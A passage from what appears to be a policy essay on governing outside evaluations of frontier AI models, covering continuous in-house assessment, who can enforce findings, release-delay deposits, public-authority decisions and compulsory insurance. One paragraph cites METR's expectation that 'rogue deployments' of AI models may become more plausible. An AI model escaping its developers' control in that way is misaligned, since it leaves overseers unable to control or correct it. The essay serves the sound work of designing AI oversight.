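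An evaluator who already works inside the company doesn't have to spend the first days of a release test learning how its systems work, and can test a model when staff start using it. Brundage and colleagues propose combining deep periodic assessments of slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, with reviews triggered by new releases or incidents and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily. They point out that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so each one should come with stated assumptions and expire when those no longer hold.

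The fifth premise is therefore false for an institute that waits for a finished model and then takes its time studying it, though it could be true for one already working inside the developer. Working inside developers makes the shortage of people worse, so the body might start with continuous assessment at the two or three developers with the most capable models.

### Who acts on a finding

Developers sometimes act on evaluations, as OpenAI did when it strengthened the safeguards for Astra. But Leicht worries that if evaluators keep publishing alarming findings that nobody acts on, and the models are released without disaster, officials will learn to ignore later findings, including one that deserves attention. He wants each evaluation to lead to a clear recommendation, ranging from "don't release this at all" to release without limits, so that people can later check whether any warnings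 were false alarms.

A recommendation needs someone with the power to carry it out. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. METR could publish its evidence, subject to redactions, but it couldn't declare on Anthropic's behalf that the threshold had been crossed.

A developer may also make the wrong decision even if it is honest and has perfect evidence. Suppose a delay costs it $400 million in sales and would prevent a disaster that does $100 billion of damage. Leaving aside what customers lose by waiting, the delay is worthwhile if the chance of the disaster is above 0.4%. But if the developer would have to pay for only $5 billion of the damage, the delay is worth it financially only if the chance is above 8%. Between 0.4% and 8%, the developer has a financial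 reason to release a model that the public would want it to hold back.

A shared body can't give itself the power to close that gap, but a contract could give it some. Each developer might agree in advance to hold a release for 30 days if a majority of the panel finds that a model has crossed a threshold, and deposit $1 billion that it forfeits if it breaks the agreement. The deposit would exceed the $400 million a developer could gain by releasing the model anyway, so the promise would be credible while the contract lasted. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could also apply pressure by writing audit requirements into their purchasing rules. But a developer can let a contract expire or decline to sell to the government, so only a law can bind one that wants to leave.

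### Relying on developers' own tests for now

Lawmakers have good reasons not to write particular tests into law. Developers know their systems best, METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, and a law passed now might require tests that stop working within a year. Some people will also conclude that developers should keep testing their own models, with outsiders checking the work.

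They are weaker reasons to leave the whole arrangement voluntary. METR found in May that Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic could have published that conclusion without asking METR to review it. Any delay also needs an end date, or at least an event that would end it. In its spring report, METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Developers who favour waiting could say in advance what result would change their minds, and let an outsider judge whether it had occurred.

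### Leaving the decision to public authorities

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be. The gap between 0.4% and 8% supports giving the final decision to a public authority, since the public would suffer most of the damage and can vote a government out.

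It seems better to divide the work than to have the public authority do all the testing itself. Brundage and colleagues warn against relying entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and speed, and ministers have already changed the agendas of the British and American institutes. A shared body could govern the evaluations by choosing the evaluators, setting the tests and publishing the findings. The public authority could then decide whether the release goes ahead and explain any departure from the panel's conclusion. If a minister overruled the shared body for bad reasons, readers could compare the decision with the published finding.

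### Leaving the risk to insurers

Compulsory insurance would give the developer a direct financial reason to delay, without anyone having to order it. If the developer and its insurer together had to pay for $20 billion of the damage instead of $5 billion, and the premium reflected this, a delay would be worthwhile to them at a 2% chance of disaster instead of 8%. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' pending requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to carry explicit cover for those risks.

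An insurer could also be wrong about the 2%, and no premium covers the other $80 billion. To set a price, it needs tests it can trust, and it has little reason to trust an evaluator the developer picked. Insurers would probably do better as customers of a shared body than as a replacement for one.
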